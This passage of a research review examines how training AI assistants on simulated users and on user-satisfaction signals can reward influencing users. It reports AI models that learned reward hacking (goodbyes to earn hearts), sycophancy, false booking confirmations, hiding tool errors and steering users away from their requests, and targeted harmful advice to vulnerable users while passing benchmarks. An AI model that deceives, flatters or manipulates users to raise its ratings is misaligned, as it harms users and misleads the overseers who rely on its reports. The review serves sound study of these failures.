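It is harder to tell whether people got better documents or just enjoyed the work more. Participants rated their own documents after a long conversation with the assistant that had helped write them, and Wu and colleagues report no ratings from independent readers. More people enjoyed working with CollabLLM, which 63.8% found highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original model. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Its questions could have uncovered what the person already wanted or led them to want something new.

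### From simulated users to real ones

Language models that play users tend to be easier to serve than people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent based on GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant uses software tools to carry out customers' requests. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users, but in 82.4 to 84.4% when one of three frontier models played the customer. Developers train such models to be clear and helpful, whereas a real customer may be vague, impatient or unwilling to answer. A developer who tests only with these simulators would overestimate the agent's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

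Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this mismatch also harms training. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same algorithm and reward, and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a larger Qwen model instructed to role-play a user, much like the simulator in CollabLLM. Another was the same larger model, further trained on messages real people had sent to ChatGPT. Language models that knew the user's goal scored the finished conversations, and these scores were the reward.

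Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each turn. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices in total.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
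| Trained with learned user, against original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with learned user, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that same simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked its replies no better than the original model's. When Suh and colleagues paired it with the learned simulator, it scored only 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the original. The assistant had adapted to the role-played user, which behaves unlike most people, and a large part of the gain depended on that simulator.

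Better role-play closes some of the gap with learned simulators. Suh and colleagues also tried role-playing simulators that began with a real user's first message or were told to be, for example, impatient. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations and scored by language models, assistants trained with these simulators beat the original assistant in 59.9% and 61.3% of cases, compared with 55.4% for plain role-play and 68.4% for the learned simulator. Using a larger model for role-play did not improve results significantly, but a larger learned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. This is probably because a stronger model playing a user writes more fluently but no more like a real user.

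These results don't refute the CollabLLM study, which also trained with a role-played user and found benefits for people. The experiments differ in model size, in the reward and in what people judged. Suh and colleagues asked participants to choose a reply at every turn. Like next-turn rewards, this may favor a complete draft over a useful question. Each conversation also continued from the chosen reply, so the final text usually came from more than one assistant. Their comparison measures how much people liked the replies, while the CollabLLM study also asked about the finished document.

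The gains from the learned simulator are largest where success depends on taste. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the assistant trained with plain role-play, and 10.2 points more in editing. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in mathematics and coding. The assistant trained with the learned simulator also did not improve significantly on the original in numerical accuracy or code correctness. Participants who preferred it described its replies as more personal, natural or organised. Both studies with people used writing tasks, so CollabLLM's gains in code and mathematics have been shown only in simulation.

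Simulated users' ratings are also only a rough guide to real users' satisfaction. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* compares them with ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from real conversations. For simulators trained to give ratings, the rank correlation was between 0.39 and 0.45, only slightly higher than for prompted models of the same size. Gemini's ratings are themselves interpretations, and it had little evidence to base them on. By its count, users criticised the assistant in 14% of their follow-up messages, praised it in just over 1%, and were neutral in the rest.

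Making a simulated user more difficult does not necessarily make it more realistic. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly removed sentences from a simulated user's replies before the assistant could read them. The simulated user received no indication that anything was missing. The researchers used GRPO to train models with two and four billion parameters, then tested them on customer service and booking tasks. Training with incomplete messages brought no reliable benefit.

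| Training of the larger model, on customer service tasks | Success with complete replies | Success with 40% of sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| With complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| With 40% of sentences removed | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Bao and colleagues made 24 such comparisons on this benchmark, at different stages of training and with different amounts of missing text. The model trained on incomplete replies did worse than the one trained on complete replies in 22 of them, and it scored 7.2 points lower on average across all 24. On the booking tasks, the larger model did about equally well with either kind of training. A likely reason these results differ from those of Suh and colleagues is that Suh and colleagues' learned simulator leaves things out the way people do, which an assistant can learn to anticipate. Random deletion has no such pattern, and it can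 make a conversation fail however well the assistant behaves.

Asking more questions didn't solve the problem either. On the booking tasks, Bao and colleagues told the assistant that the customer's replies might be incomplete. It then asked five times as often after a gap, but the success rate rose by only 1.9 points for the untrained assistant and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained with complete replies. When they went back to the points where information had been lost, a single request at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every gap. The assistants had trouble recognising what was missing, and wrongly flagged as missing about half of the details they already had.

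Ordinary GRPO does little to correct this, because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Bao and colleagues therefore had the assistant write down, before each action, what the task required and what it still lacked. During training, they compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. After a short stage of imitation followed by this training, the smaller model succeeded on 76.8% of booking tasks with incomplete replies, compared with 72.0% after ordinary GRPO. All the customers were simulated.

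Phan and colleagues report a similar improvement from a more realistic simulator. They trained it on human conversations, on people's accounts of why they had sent a message, and on 13 habits of real users, such as shifting requirements and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with it scored 29.5 on average across eight environments, against 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. The advantage held when the agents were tested with nine other simulated users, none of which had been used in training. They did not test the agents with people, so it is unknown whether the gain would hold with real users.

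## Why can the same objective reward changing the user?

CollabLLM's simulated users have a goal that the assistant can't change, but real users change their minds as they talk, sometimes because of what the assistant has written. If a user would have rated a draft 0.6 at the start of a conversation but rates the same draft 0.8 at the end, anyone training on real users' ratings has to decide which rating should count, a choice the simulations leave out.

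Carroll and colleagues study this question with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. To the situations $s$ and actions $a$ of ordinary reinforcement learning, they add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, and they give each cognitive state its own reward function $R_\theta$. Two states of mind can therefore score the same act differently, and the system's action affects which state of mind comes next:

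$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In this model it isn't enough to ask for the most reward, because the developer also has to choose whose scores to add up. An obvious choice is to let the person score each step as she sees it at the time. This gives the real-time reward objective:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A system can raise this sum by serving the person's current wishes better or by changing her state of mind so that she gives higher scores. Both kinds of gain count equally. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to optimizing this objective, and so does an assistant that learns from a rating after every turn.

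The formal definition of an influence incentive uses the same notation. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states a person goes through, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ the inactive policy and $\pi^*$ a policy that maximises the objective. The objective carries an influence incentive if, for every such $\pi^*$,

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

If a runner would have lost interest in marathons anyway, her change of mind doesn't count as influence. If a policy that leaves her alone scores as well as any other, the objective creates no incentive to influence her. Both tests depend on what "doing nothing" means, which is hard to define. For a news recommender, Carroll and colleagues take it to mean showing ordinary news, though they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. For a writing assistant, it might mean that the user writes alone, in which case almost any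 useful assistant changes what she believes. An objective that meets the definition therefore needs a closer look, but many such objectives will be harmless.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he changes back as soon as the system stops. Of the four scores below, his two for being shown the theories come from the main text, and the other two come from an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

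| Bob's state of mind | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Doing nothing for $H$ steps earns $10H$. Showing him the theories throughout costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one, a total of $100(H-2)$. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and inaction 20. Over three, influence earns 100 and inaction 30, so influence pays from the third step on. (One appendix table lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which fits neither these values nor the main text.)

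Adding up Bob's scores assumes that a point from one state of mind is worth the same as a point from another, and the ratings can't confirm that. Bob could replace the −100 with a larger penalty to reflect all the years he would spend as the conspiracy theorist he dreads becoming. But Carroll and colleagues argue that the Bob who had become one could then raise his own scores too, and the two would keep responding to each other forever.

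A second appendix example makes it harder to defend the sum as respect for the person's new wishes. In her original state of mind, the person scores inaction by the system 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, she scores them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but the real-time objective still favours influence whenever at least one more step follows, because she scores both actions 20 points higher once influenced.

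Influence that the objective rewards is not always bad. Bob's missing scores came from an example about Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. Her scores are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories. We can tell from the scores that influence is rewarded, but we need more information to judge whether it is acceptable.

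### Persuading a user to accept a rough draft

The same thing can happen with an assistant and far less dramatic numbers. Suppose a user is writing a grant application and wants a source for every claim. The assistant's drafts are rough, and she rates each turn 0.6. The assistant could spend two turns arguing that reviewers only skim applications and never check sources. She finds this irritating and rates those turns 0.4. But she comes to believe it, and from then on she rates equally rough drafts 0.8. Over $H$ turns, persuasion changes the total by

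$$-0.2 \cdot 2 + 0.2\,(H-2) = 0.2\,(H-4)$$

Compared with leaving her alone, persuasion loses 0.2 over three turns, breaks even over four and gains 1.2 over ten. At four turns there is no influence incentive by the definition above, because the two do equally well. Discounting later turns can also remove the incentive. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.71, persuasion produces no net gain however long the conversation lasts.

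Now suppose the developer records the user's goal at the start, a fully sourced application, and scores every turn against it. The rough drafts still score 0.6 after she has lowered her standards, because the recorded goal hasn't changed. Persuasion reduces the total score by 0.4, and later turns never make up the loss, no matter how many are counted. Persuasion also gains nothing if the developer scores only the finished application.

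This protection ends when the recorded goal is replaced. If the assistant persuades her this month to accept a lower standard and asks for her goal again next month, she will give the lower standard and the assistant will score better. Scoring by initial wishes can also harm a user who would have been right to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant scored by his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

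A rating given at the end of the conversation is even riskier. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective final reward, because the person scores everything that came before from their last state of mind. If Bob rates the system this way, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 after a single step, compared with 10 otherwise, because he no longer holds the views that would have led him to give −100. The user with the grant application may likewise forgive the two irritating turns once she agrees with them. Many multi-turn objectives rely on a judgement of the finished conversation, so it matters a great deal whether the user makes that judgement or it comes from a check against her original goal.

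### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers before Carroll and colleagues disagreed about whether short horizons prevent influence or cause it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- More kinds of influence become possible, because a system can't carry out a plan of five steps in training that looks only three steps ahead.
- Influence has more time to repay its cost, as with the rough draft.
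- Harms that appear late start to count against the influence that caused them.

One appendix example shows all three. Doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence takes two steps to work and loses 10 at each. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually falling below zero, as when enthusiasm wears off and turns to regret.

| Horizon in steps | Total for influence | Total for doing nothing | Result |
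|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Influence is not yet possible |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Influence does not pay |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence still pays |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Influence no longer pays |

A developer who knew only that influencing the user is rewarded at a horizon of ten steps couldn't tell whether to shorten or lengthen the horizon. Either change would remove the incentive here, but only if it were large enough.

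A longer horizon doesn't remove the incentive to influence the user when the benefit of that influence lasts. Theorem 1 in the paper by Carroll and colleagues proves this for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible states of mind and starts in the first. A particular action in a situation the system can reach moves her permanently into the second. There are finitely many situations, and no action's result depends on chance. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed, by some fixed margin, the best average the system can achieve without ever causing the change, then the real-time objective creates an incentive to influence her at every sufficiently long horizon.

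The reasoning is the same as in the rough-draft example. Bringing about the change loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain afterwards grows with every step and eventually exceeds that loss. If the user never raises her standards again, her average rating is 0.8 after persuasion and 0.6 without it, so the theorem applies. It doesn't apply to Bob, who recovers when the system stops, although influencing him still increases the total reward. The theorem also doesn't specify how many turns are needed. If persuasion raised later ratings by only 0.001 per turn, it would take more than 400 turns to make up the same loss. Few conversations last that long, but an objective that covers years of a user's interactions could include that many turns.

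### When a short horizon is worse

Clickbait shows the opposite problem, a horizon that is too short. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, a misleading headline gets a better reaction than ordinary news at first, but the reader becomes disillusioned and reacts worse to everything that follows. With invented scores, a trusting reader might give ordinary news 5 and clickbait 8, then give everything 1 after one piece of clickbait. A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 9 and showing ordinary news twice earns 10, so a system with a two-step horizon chooses ordinary news.

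The best plan over two steps, however, is news first and clickbait second, for a total of 13, because the disillusionment then comes after the last score. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern at any longer horizon with a known last step. If the system instead replans at every step, looking two steps ahead, it always postpones the clickbait and never shows it. An assistant's flattering review of an essay works much like clickbait. It earns a good rating tonight, and the essay gets a poor mark next week, after the session has ended.

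Carroll and colleagues recount that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but they warn that the same change could reward a different kind of influence. A recommender that looks one step ahead can learn to use clickbait, but it can't learn a slow strategy for making people addicted. One that looks far ahead may learn to avoid clickbait and make people addicted instead. Their example is hypothetical, and they consider it an open question whether real recommenders have learned such strategies.

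### The case for optimising long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for looking beyond the next turn. In *Position*, they argue that next-turn signals cause much of the harm assistants do when people ask for personal advice. They want developers to offer at least one widely available, optional mode trained for long-term well-being, while keeping ordinary preference training as the default for tasks such as coding and summarising.

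Their argument relies on the third effect of a longer horizon. Suppose a user keeps asking whether someone she likes is losing interest, and the assistant tells her each time that he is probably just busy. Each reply is kind and may be correct. Over several weeks, the reassurance keeps her from facing the situation honestly, but the score for a single reply doesn't include that harm. A rater comparing two replies prefers the comforting one, so training makes comforting replies more likely. A longer horizon would at least allow the harm to count. It would therefore be unfair to treat next-turn training as a neutral alternative to long-term objectives, because it already rewards telling people what they want to hear.

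Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals days or weeks after a conversation. Developers could first use the answers for evaluation and then, once the answers have been validated, for training. The most direct version trains the assistant to favour conversations that lead to less regret or more clarity. A version that needs fewer resources trains a second model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation and uses its predictions as rewards during the conversation.

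Whether this escapes the influence incentive depends on who judges the outcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained on her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to change her habits. She ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied. If a developer asks her a month later whether she regrets anything, she sincerely says no, because the assistant has already soothed her worries. Training on that answer would amount to using the final reward objective with a longer delay.

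The delay helps when a user is talked into something but thinks better of it within a week, because the follow-up can record her regret. If she stays persuaded, the follow-up counts the influence as a success. Training on delayed answers would therefore discourage influence that wears off and favour influence that lasts, which is good when the assistant has taught her something true but bad when it has permanently lowered her expectations.

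Choosing each reply by its predicted outcome, as with CollabLLM's reward, doesn't avoid the problem either, because it is a way of planning ahead. Carroll and colleagues show this for recommenders that choose each item by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as session watch time, which YouTube used in 2016. If the developer keeps retraining the predictor on the results of the system's own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the same behaviour as one that plans over the whole session.

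Anderson and colleagues also propose letting users choose whether the assistant carries out instructions, thinks along with them or challenges them as a coach. The assistant would have to explain why it disagrees, and users could overrule it or leave the mode. These controls protect Alice as long as she can still recognise that the assistant is steering her away from her plan. Once she has stopped caring about the plan, she has no reason to use them. Anderson and colleagues also want training to put explicit limits on manipulation, but a developer has to detect manipulation to limit it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses how hard manipulation is to define and measure when nobody designed the system to manipulate.

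Some parts of the proposal are less prone to this problem. Measuring progress towards a goal that Alice recorded on the first day would reveal what happened to her, while measuring progress towards whatever goals she has at the follow-up would not. Scores for single replies, such as whether a reply invites her to consider another perspective, don't automatically improve when she changes, though Anderson and colleagues note that researchers would first have to show that such behaviour leads to good outcomes. Follow-up surveys used only for evaluation can show a developer that the comforting assistant leaves people worse off by their own account, without training the next model to change what people report.

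Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to specify the long-term objective, and that techniques for passing a delayed reward back to earlier turns don't help with that choice. Some researchers try to write an objective that permits only good influence. For example, Carroll and colleagues require that users, in every state of mind, prefer the system to its absence, while *Constructive Alignment* (2026) caps how far and how fast preferences may shift. The argument for a longer horizon is sound when users come to recognise the harm, but much weaker when part of the harm is that they stop minding it.

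### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

Whether training finds the influence that an objective rewards can depend on how the assistant behaves at the start. In the rough-draft example, two turns of persuasion gain 1.2 over ten turns, but suppose one turn alone costs 0.2 and achieves nothing. If the assistant tries persuasion with probability $p$ at each of the first two turns, independently, the expected change in its total is

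$$1.2\,p^2 - 0.2 \cdot 2p(1-p) = 1.6\,p^2 - 0.4\,p$$

This falls as $p$ rises from zero to 1/8, then climbs. An assistant that rarely tries persuasion mostly fails at it, so training teaches it to stop. One that starts out trying it often enough learns to do it more. The two end up behaving in opposite ways even though they have the same objective and the same incentive to influence users. So a developer can't conclude from one model's good behavior that the objective is safe, especially if the next model is better at persuasion or tries a wider range of replies.

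Such behaviour can also be hard to notice in training experiments. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on training a model to earn users' thumbs-up, Carroll (2024) describes how rewards rose as intended while harmful replies appeared only very rarely.

Influence doesn't require a plan, either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards only acting at random. If random actions happen to change what people want, every policy that maximises this objective influences them. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence people, even though the influence adds nothing to the reward. Other researchers would call it a side effect and reserve the word "incentive" for cases in which changing the person is a means to a higher score. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are reliably harmless. The distinction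 matters when a developer looks for a remedy, because scoring against the original goal stops the rough-draft assistant from raising its score by persuasion but doesn't stop an assistant from lowering a user's standards by accident.

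## What goes wrong when user satisfaction is the reward?

Users of commercial assistants constantly react to replies by giving a thumbs-up, sending a heart or ending the conversation. Developers can turn these reactions into a reward at almost no cost. The reactions also come from people who brought their own problems to the assistant, whereas paid raters judge other people's conversations against written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes how Meta trained models for its Meta AI chatbot on the hearts that users gave its messages.

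They chose hearts over thumbs partly because giving hearts was more strongly associated with coming back. Users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning hearts brings people back, since someone who already likes the chatbot is likely both to give hearts and to return.

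### Hearts and farewells

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raising that share to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance of a heart from a reply and up to ten turns before it. The estimates were good on average, correlating at 0.95 across ten earlier chatbot models with the changes Meta had seen in live tests in how often messages got hearts.

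Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both learned from paid raters, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
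| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%. This is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many.

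The paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. The formula that links reward scores to preferences makes the drop easier to interpret. By that formula, a difference of 0.25 points means that a typical reply from the version without hearts would win about 56% of comparisons with one from the version with the highest weight. This moderate loss affects all kinds of replies, while the gain is 280 more hearts per million.

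The model earned some of those hearts by saying goodbye. People often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. The trained model began to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one example, the user has only said hello, and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, it repeatedly says goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a question. However, Han and colleagues were counting closing offers such as "How can I help you further?", so this isn't evidence that clarifying questions disappeared.

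Users who gave a heart at the end of a good conversation were probably responding to earlier replies, but the reward model credited the farewell. This is reward hacking under a next-turn reward, and nothing in the results suggests that users' wishes had changed. Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in answer to a greeting.

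Sharing the credit for a heart among all of a conversation's replies would also reduce the assistant's incentive to say goodbye early. However, it would reward each earlier reply for whatever made the user more likely to send a heart, including flattery or persuading them to expect less. Hearts would do little to prevent this, since the reward model was bad at telling true replies from false ones, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be particularly open to influence.

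### Why another Meta team kept user signals out of direct training

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a different Meta product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement, so it was open to learning from users' behaviour. It trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. But it judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in online reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit.

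Users often don't give a thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question, but they do give one to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scores long answers higher than clarifying questions.

The spreadsheet with ambiguous dates shows what this does to training. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 10% of sheets that are right at the first attempt, 9% of right sheets that follow a question, and 5% of sheets corrected after a wrong guess. They never give one to a question or a wrong sheet. (These figures are invented.) If a guess is right with probability $p$, a next-turn reward gives it $0.1p$ on average and gives the question nothing, so guessing wins unless it is certain to be wrong. Over two turns, the question earns 0.09 and the guess earns

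$$0.10\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.05\,p$$

and asking wins whenever $p$ is below 0.8. The users and their thumbs are the same in both calculations. Next-turn credit thus erases the very gain that CollabLLM and similar methods produce, the habit of asking before guessing. A longer horizon restores it, but also gives the assistant time to profit from persuading the user.

Nie and colleagues also found that their models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest reply. This would do limited harm in their training, because they optimised only the last reply to a stored conversation. If every candidate reply gets the same bonus because the user was already cheerful, the bonus cancels when the candidates are compared. In training on whole conversations, however, the assistant writes half of the history. If it cheers the user up in the second turn,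 it can receive the bonus in every later turn, regardless of the quality of its replies.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore score a reply by the kind of conversation it appears in instead of by its quality. An assistant that can steer the conversation could then raise its score by moving it towards the kinds that users rate most generously.

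Finally, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the reward model learns to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said in May that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Because the update contained other changes too, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from these ratings, but the episode shows that a large developer can test a model and still release it with this problem.

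The character team still used its predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, but only as additional scores for choosing which sampled replies the next model should imitate. The main reward was based on trained annotators' comparisons of replies. Using the predictions only for selection limits how much their flaws can affect training, because the model learns from a fixed set of replies and can't keep searching for ones that score higher.

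The team also had in mind the recent failure of its twelfth version, V12. Before V12's release, its replies beat the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons in the reward-model test based on user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but in only 43.7% in the same kind of test based on internal conversations. In the live test, the number of people engaging barely changed (+0.05% on the team's measure of breadth), and those who engaged used the product 2.9% less. The team concluded that V12 had overfitted to the reward model for user traffic, and afterwards treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

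V12 is weaker evidence against satisfaction signals than it may seem. Nie and colleagues don't say that they trained V12 directly on thumbs or hearts, and a reward learned from annotators can be overoptimised in the same way. They also judged the failure by engagement, so a version that kept people chatting longer would have counted as a success even if they gained nothing from it. Live tests of this kind can reveal that a reward model's scores no longer predict users' behaviour, but not whether that behaviour is good for the users.

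### Satisfied customers whose task had failed

Satisfaction would be a less risky reward if it indicated whether the assistant had done its job. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this in *GAUGE* using τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer service tasks, where mostly automatic checks establish whether the assistant made the right changes in a shop's or airline's database. Three people who didn't know the results rated 150 conversations from 1 to 7. They agreed well with one another, but their ratings had no clear relation to success (rank correlation −0.15, p = 0.07).

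Bodhwani and colleagues emphasise that 57.5% of the conversations rated at least 5 had failed (23 of 40). With so few conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 71%. The failure rate for the whole sample was nearly identical, at 57.3% (86 of 150), and the 110 conversations with lower ratings also failed at that rate (63 of 110). High satisfaction therefore didn't indicate success or failure in this sample.

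Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately balanced the sample, so it doesn't represent customer service in general. Their tables suggest that it came from conversations with twelve versions of one assistant, four of which they had deliberately impaired. One of the four had to stop after six steps. It completed no tasks, yet its average rating was 4.64, the highest of the impaired versions and higher than several that worked. Its conversations broke off while it still sounded helpful. A real customer would notice being cut off, so a shop can't use the 57.5% figure to estimate how many of its own satisfied customers it has failed.

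The raters also read conversations in which a language model played the customer. Someone whose own order was at stake might judge more strictly. The raters' instructions were to rate the feeling of being served, not the mechanics, so their ratings are weaker evidence about the outcome.

Even so, some of these conversations would have fooled many real customers. In one, a customer asks the assistant to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. The assistant says it has made both changes, and he leaves satisfied, but one order is unchanged. The raters gave this conversation 5.5 on average. If asked for a thumbs-up then, the customer would have had no reason to refuse, because he would discover the mistake only when the wrong shirt arrived.

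A larger set of about 3,700 conversations with 25 assistants, none of them deliberately impaired, showed a similar but weaker pattern. Language models did the rating this time. When the judge saw only what the customer saw and rated how the conversation felt, 32.7% of the conversations it found satisfying had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. When the judge also saw the task and the assistant's actions in the database, and its instructions covered policy and whether the problem was solved, the figure fell to 20.0%. The two judges differed in both instructions and evidence, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It does suggest that a judge who can't see the assistant's actions lacks information that even a careful reading of the conversation won't provide.

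If satisfaction is nearly unrelated to success, training on it rewards an assistant mainly for sounding as if it has solved the problem. The T-shirt customer's rating depended on his belief about the order, and the assistant could change that belief more easily than the order itself.

### What simulated users taught a model to do

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, to earn high user ratings. Other language models simulated the users and rated each reply. The researchers added up the ratings in each conversation, trained the model to favour the highest-rated conversations and avoid the lowest-rated ones, and repeated the process with the updated model.

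In one two-turn setting, a user asks for help booking a trip, but the booking tool always returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tend to give bad ratings when told about the error, and after training, the model mostly stopped mentioning it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through. Other times it kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea, for example because of the weather in New York. These responses can change what the user wants as well as what she believes. If questioning the trip persuades her to stay home, the assistant no longer has a failed booking to explain.

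The other two-turn setting is closer to an influence incentive in the formal sense. A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes for the first time. The assistant gives advice, the user decides, and her decision affects how she rates the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues designed the simulation so that users who go ahead enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards. During training, the model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. A single-reply reward would have missed part of the gain in ratings, because that part comes in the second turn, after the user has acted.

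Williams and colleagues call this second setting unrealistic, and in both settings they designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore don't indicate how often real people would reward such advice. But in these settings, training taught the models within a few rounds to influence users in ways the objective rewarded, even though the starting model rarely attempted it. Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

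### Harm aimed at a few users

It may seem that a small number of easily influenced users couldn't affect training much. Suppose they make up a fraction $f$ of all users, and that a harmful reply gains $g$ in ratings with them but loses $l$ with everyone else. Giving the harmful reply to everyone pays only if

$$f g > (1-f)\, l$$

With $f = 0.02$, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But if the assistant can recognise the vulnerable users, it can give the harmful reply only to them, which increases its reward however small $f$ is.

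Williams and colleagues found this pattern in single-turn conversations in which users asked a chatbot for the kind of support they might seek from a therapist. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward encouragement of drug use or violence, the model learned to encourage those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from their background descriptions, which at first included signs of gullibility. The targeting persisted in a further test that left gullibility out of the descriptions. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has a great deal of information about its user, so users are more exposed to this targeting than paid raters, about whom a model usually has no individual information.

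Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect with ordinary tests. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests include almost nothing like a conversation with the users it had learned to target.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

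The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. None of the four versions of this filter was best in every case. Filtering often helped, but in the booking setting it changed how the model influenced users. The model stopped telling users it had made bookings when it hadn't, and more often steered them away from wanting to book at all. A filter can recognise a false confirmation fairly reliably, but a question about the weather in New York is suspicious only to someone who knows why the assistant asked it.

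When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost never led it to drop the harmful advice. Instead, it usually justified the advice as being for the user's own good. They suggest that training had distorted the reasoning to fit the rewarded behaviour, although written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

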